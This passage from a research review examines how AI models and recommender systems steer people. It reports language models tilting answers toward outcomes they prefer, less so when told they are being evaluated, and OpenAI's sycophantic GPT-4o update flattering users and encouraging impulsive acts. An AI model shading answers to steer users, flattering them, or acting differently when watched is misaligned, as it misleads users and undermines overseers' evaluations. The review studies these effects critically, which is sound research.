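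The giraffe bet meets that condition. Swapping the causes reversed the direction of the bias, which rules out a habit of guessing high or low. Qwen's reasoning also mentioned the donation as a reason for its estimate, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. When Betley and colleagues told the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank in almost all of them and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7. This might be because no donation would follow from a test, which would support anticipation, or equally because the models answer more carefully when told that someone is checking.

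A better experiment would keep the question the same and change only how the listener will react. In the bet, the user could say that the money has already gone to charity. In the advice study, the user could say that they always do the opposite of what an AI recommends. Researchers could also reverse the model's own preference, as Pradhan and colleagues did by changing activations. The explanations predict different results:

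| What the researchers change | Biased reasoning | Trained style | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener will do the opposite | Same tilt | Same tilt | Tilt reverses |
| Nobody will act on the answer | Same tilt | Same tilt | Tilt disappears |
| The model's preference switches sides | Tilt reverses | Same tilt | Tilt reverses |

The last row is already evidence against trained style as a full explanation for Qwen and Ministral, because their advice reversed. The first two rows remain untested. The cheap-talk game allows an even more precise test. If the true number is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12, a model that anticipates reactions should report 0.52 to a listener who takes numbers at face value and 0.64 to one who subtracts 0.12. A model that only adds the two numbers in the prompt would report 0.52 to both.

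None of the three main studies measured the tilt's effect on a real listener, so even a clear result would not show how much it matters to people. The user with the bet was fictional, a formula received the messages in the cheap-talk game, and language models scored the advice on contested questions. The eight-week experiment on basic income found that occasional covert arguments had little effect, but an investor or a job seeker may ask one question and act on the answer the same day. Researchers could randomly give such people the answers that Claude writes for Anthropic or for a rival, with the company names removed, and compare their decisions.

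## Evidence from deployed systems

Some organisations have run randomized comparisons of this kind on systems in daily use. Participants packed real orders, applied for real jobs or scrolled through their own feeds, so their actions had consequences outside the study.

### When workers override the advice

Employees often ignore software that recommends decisions to them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts who overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

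That average combines gains and losses. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know why customers want it. A designer who counted every override as a mistake would push merchants to defer to the tool even on growing products, where their overrides raised profits.

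People may often override a machine's advice because they haven't been able to learn how accurate it is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which someone receives a machine's advice on a decision such as whether to take a biopsy. A doctor who skips the biopsy doesn't find out whether the patient was ill, and so can't tell whether the machine was right. Even a rational doctor can therefore fail to discover how good the machine is and keep overruling it from time to time.

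Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba departed from its software's instructions on 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packers knew better, because the software ignored that soft items fold or compress into a smaller box. In other cases they switched to a larger box, perhaps because they found the recommended packing too difficult or laborious. Alibaba redesigned the software to allow for these deviations.

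The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box. They changed the instructions wherever the predicted chance of a move was above 50%, and randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among these packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%. Average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The model seems to have greatly overestimated how likely workers were to switch to a larger box. Workers with the old instructions did so on only 29.5% of the packages it rated above 50%. But that is about five times the overall rate of deviation, so the model was still good at finding the instructions worth changing.

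Alibaba corrected its packing instructions rather than trying to persuade workers to follow them, much as an adviser might recommend an easier exercise plan. Workers followed the new instructions more often, but that alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the instructions may only specify the box a worker would have chosen anyway. The shorter packing time is better evidence, though any extra cardboard used would offset some of that gain.

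Other researchers have tried to change the worker instead. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca of managers who set prices. The managers seemed to pay more attention to stock and sales than to revenue, so the researchers tried two ways of making revenue more prominent. Dietvorst and colleagues made people more willing to use an algorithm by giving them some control over its output. Neither approach requires a false statement, but both can make people more likely to follow bad advice as easily as good.

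### Measuring the power to steer

A warehouse can count how often its packers obey. A search engine gives its users no instructions, so researchers need a different measure of its influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it could change its users' behaviour, on average, by any action open to it:

performative power = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between what each user does now and what that user would do under f

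Suppose a video site could reorder its front page in two ways. The first would make every viewer watch 2 minutes more sport a day. The second would make half the viewers watch 10 minutes more sport and the other half 10 minutes less. The second leaves average sport viewing unchanged, but it gives the site a performative power of 10 minutes, because performative power measures the size of each person's change regardless of direction.

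The definition takes the largest effect of any action, so measuring the effect of one action gives a lower limit. Hardt and colleagues took such a measurement from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an ad in the first position instead of the second raised clicks per display by 0.0048, a 21% increase from about 0.0233. To apply this figure to a whole population, Hardt and colleagues assume that the ads one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks on.

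Outsiders can also run experiments without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranges a participant's search results in the background, imitating an update to the search algorithm. This let them estimate how much a search engine can steer web traffic by reordering its results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a regulator could use the measure in advance to assess whether a platform could plausibly cause a certain change, or afterwards to estimate the effect of something the platform did.

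Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of just learning how they behave. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can do almost no better than fit its model to existing data, provided that small changes in the data have only small effects on its loss. In their model of a market, competition between two firms with interchangeable services eliminates this power, while a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. But the advertising estimate cannot show that a firm has little to gain from steering, because it is a lower limit on the firm's power and applying the result requires an upper limit.

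Hardt and colleagues treat power as a potential for harm and say that establishing actual harm requires further arguments. Products in the first position get extra clicks whether or not they are useful.

### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

Whether a platform's power to steer users helps them depends on how it ranks their options. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of ranking vacancies in two experiments with the French public employment service. They began with two existing rankings. One scored vacancies by how well they matched the occupation, skills, location, pay and other conditions that job seekers had asked for. The other, trained on past hires, mainly reflected a person's chance of getting each job.

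The two rankings had little in common. On average, the top vacancy in the hiring ranking came 2,027th in the preference ranking, and the top vacancy in the preference ranking came 4,403rd in the hiring ranking. An application to a typical vacancy recommended on preferences had an estimated 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for one recommended on hiring prospects.

Bied and colleagues then worked out what a recommender should rank by if its aim is to benefit the job seeker. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is

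p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where p is the chance that an application succeeds and σ measures how much individual tastes vary. Δ is the amount by which the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, given the chance of success and the costs of applying and being rejected.

When people apply to very few of the vacancies they see, a vacancy's value to a job seeker is almost proportional to their chance of applying multiplied by their chance of getting the job if they apply. Suppose a job seeker has a 1% chance of applying for one vacancy and a 2% chance of getting it if they apply. For a second vacancy, the chances are 0.6% and 6%. The products are 0.02% and 0.036%, so the second vacancy is worth almost twice as much to the job seeker, but a recommender trained to predict applications would rank the first one higher.

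In the first experiment, in March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five algorithms. Those who got the preference ranking clicked on 4.2% of their vacancies. The most successful algorithm took the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring prospects and sorted them by preference. It raised the click rate by 0.64 percentage points and received the highest ratings.

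For the second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers enrolled 30,973 people and added new algorithms, including one that predicted applications and another that predicted hires but also used information about applications and preferences. Both led to roughly twice the application rate of the preference ranking, though people still applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw.

The algorithm that used all three kinds of information came close to the theoretical best on the model's measure of benefit, and the one trained only on applications did nearly as well. Predicting behaviour was therefore a fairly good substitute for serving people's interests in this case, possibly because an application takes effort and thought. Video feeds learn from much more casual actions, so the result may not apply to them.

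The measure of benefit depends on the model, which assumes that job seekers know their chances of success. The experiments provide little direct evidence about hiring. The first led to only three recorded hires, and in the second, the preference ranking led to 0.42 hires per thousand recommended vacancies. Everyone in both experiments received recommendations, so the results cannot show whether any of the algorithms was better than making no recommendations. The algorithms also did not account for competition between applicants, which would lower each applicant's chances if the service sent many people to the same vacancy.

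### A bedtime reminder that kept people watching

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once they had received one. The campaign relied on the assumption that people who heard the reminder would put down their phones.

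During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's reactions to the clips. It had seldom shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence that those users would enjoy them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. Games, anime and other subjects popular with fans of celebrity content took up a larger share of recommendations after the campaign, while news and books took up less. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same.

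Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from these additional viewers, a single clip of under thirty seconds would have raised their late-night use by 93%. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations in the treated group rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06%.

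Such a small change in the mix of subjects could hardly cause so large a rise in viewing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each subject, since people became more likely to watch what it offered in almost every category. They cannot fully rule out that the celebrities strengthened users' attachment to the platform. Their theory also predicts that the recommender would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

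The experiment established that users' behaviour changed, but Luo and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve a change in taste. If they are right, the recommender found something users already liked, whereas the simulated recommenders that shifted preferences created the tastes they later served. The researchers didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so the extra viewing could mean that people found better videos, slept less, or both.

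### Feeds and political opinions

Political surveys can measure whether a feed changes people's attitudes as well as their viewing. Researchers working with Meta put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Behaviour was easier to change than attitudes. Luo and colleagues report that drastic changes, such as leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological feed, reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50%.

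Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that experiments that switched off a feed's algorithm could not determine whether it had already influenced people. A 2023 experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

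Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made opinions more conservative. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between the parties, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes in its summary of the experiment.

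The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and users began to follow some of the activists. Those who later switched the algorithm off still followed these accounts, so many of the same activists appeared in their chronological feed.

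The effect could therefore last without any lasting change in what people want. Part of the algorithm's influence remains in the list of accounts people follow, just as the bedtime campaign's influence may have remained in the recommender's records. To isolate a change in preferences, researchers could give both groups identical new feeds, with no old follows or viewing history, and see whether they still chose differently. The comparison between switching on and switching off is also weakened because people who already used the chronological feed may differ from those who used the algorithmic one, and may have been easier to influence.

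Engagement is also a poor guide to how people feel about what they see. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which toxic content attracted more engagement. They also cite an observational study by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets the platform had recommended. Ranking a feed by predicted replies favors tweets that draw angry replies, while ranking it by what users say they want to see might leave those tweets out.

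Stray and colleagues tested alternatives to engagement ranking on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 US presidential election. For up to six months, a browser extension changed participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds using one of five ranking methods, while a control group kept the normal feeds. One method added stories from 95 news sources. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. That method still depends on a model of how people will react, but it selects for approval across party lines instead of clicks.

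Across the five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts down the feed and found a similar change of 2.1 degrees.

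The new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Less polarizing feeds therefore don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, political knowledge or empathy for the other side.

These effects are small, and the one on polarization is barely statistically significant. The researchers had specified ten outcomes in advance, and testing ten outcomes at the 5% level would produce one false positive in every two such studies on average. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it. The researchers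 measured attitudes while the altered feeds were still running, so the experiment does not show how long the change would last after the feeds returned to normal.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

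OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

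Some invented scores show how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

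OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
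| A specific release test for flattery | Nothing, because OpenAI had no such test | None |

The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the new training rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

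By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for flattery. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had also promised to refine its training methods and the model's instructions. But in its longer account, OpenAI described the ratings as often useful and didn't commit to removing them from training.

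In that first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ratings of single answers would miss any later loss of trust, just as clicks do with clickbait.

The episode shows that training on real users' approval can cause problems outside a simulation. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurement of each change's effect. The simulated chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings also singled out vulnerable users, but OpenAI reported nothing of that kind. It found that memory, which could help a chatbot tell users apart, sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no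 evidence that memory did so broadly.

### Effects without a visible objective

OpenAI could connect the flattery to a reward because it knew what it had rewarded. Outsiders who find an effect usually have to guess the objective behind it. The conservative shift on X, for example, has several possible explanations. Engineers could have deliberately promoted conservative posts. The system could have been maximizing engagement without regard to politics, and activists' posts could have attracted more of it. Or the developers could have trained the system on the behaviour of users who already preferred conservative posts. The experiment compared two feeds, so it measured only the combined effect of all their differences.

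The bedtime campaign was meant to encourage people to sleep, but an outsider who knew only that the platform had promoted certain clips at 1 a.m., and that night-time viewing had then risen by 15%, might conclude that it had chosen the clips to keep people awake. The platform's recommender, however, ranks videos by predicted actions such as viewing time, with weights that reflect business goals. It could therefore favor videos that keep people watching even if the platform sincerely wanted them to sleep.

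Even researchers who work with a company may not get enough information to settle the matter. The platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how much it had raised the clips' scores, and they used later changes in people's feeds to infer what the recommender had learned. Failing to find an effect doesn't settle the matter either. A system could have an incentive to change political opinions but be unable to, or it could have changed them years before the experiment began.

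Researchers who use browser extensions avoid part of this problem because they write the ranking rule themselves and know what it favours. Stray and colleagues could say what each of their five methods was designed to promote. But they compared those methods with the platforms' own rankings, and only the platforms know exactly what those favour.
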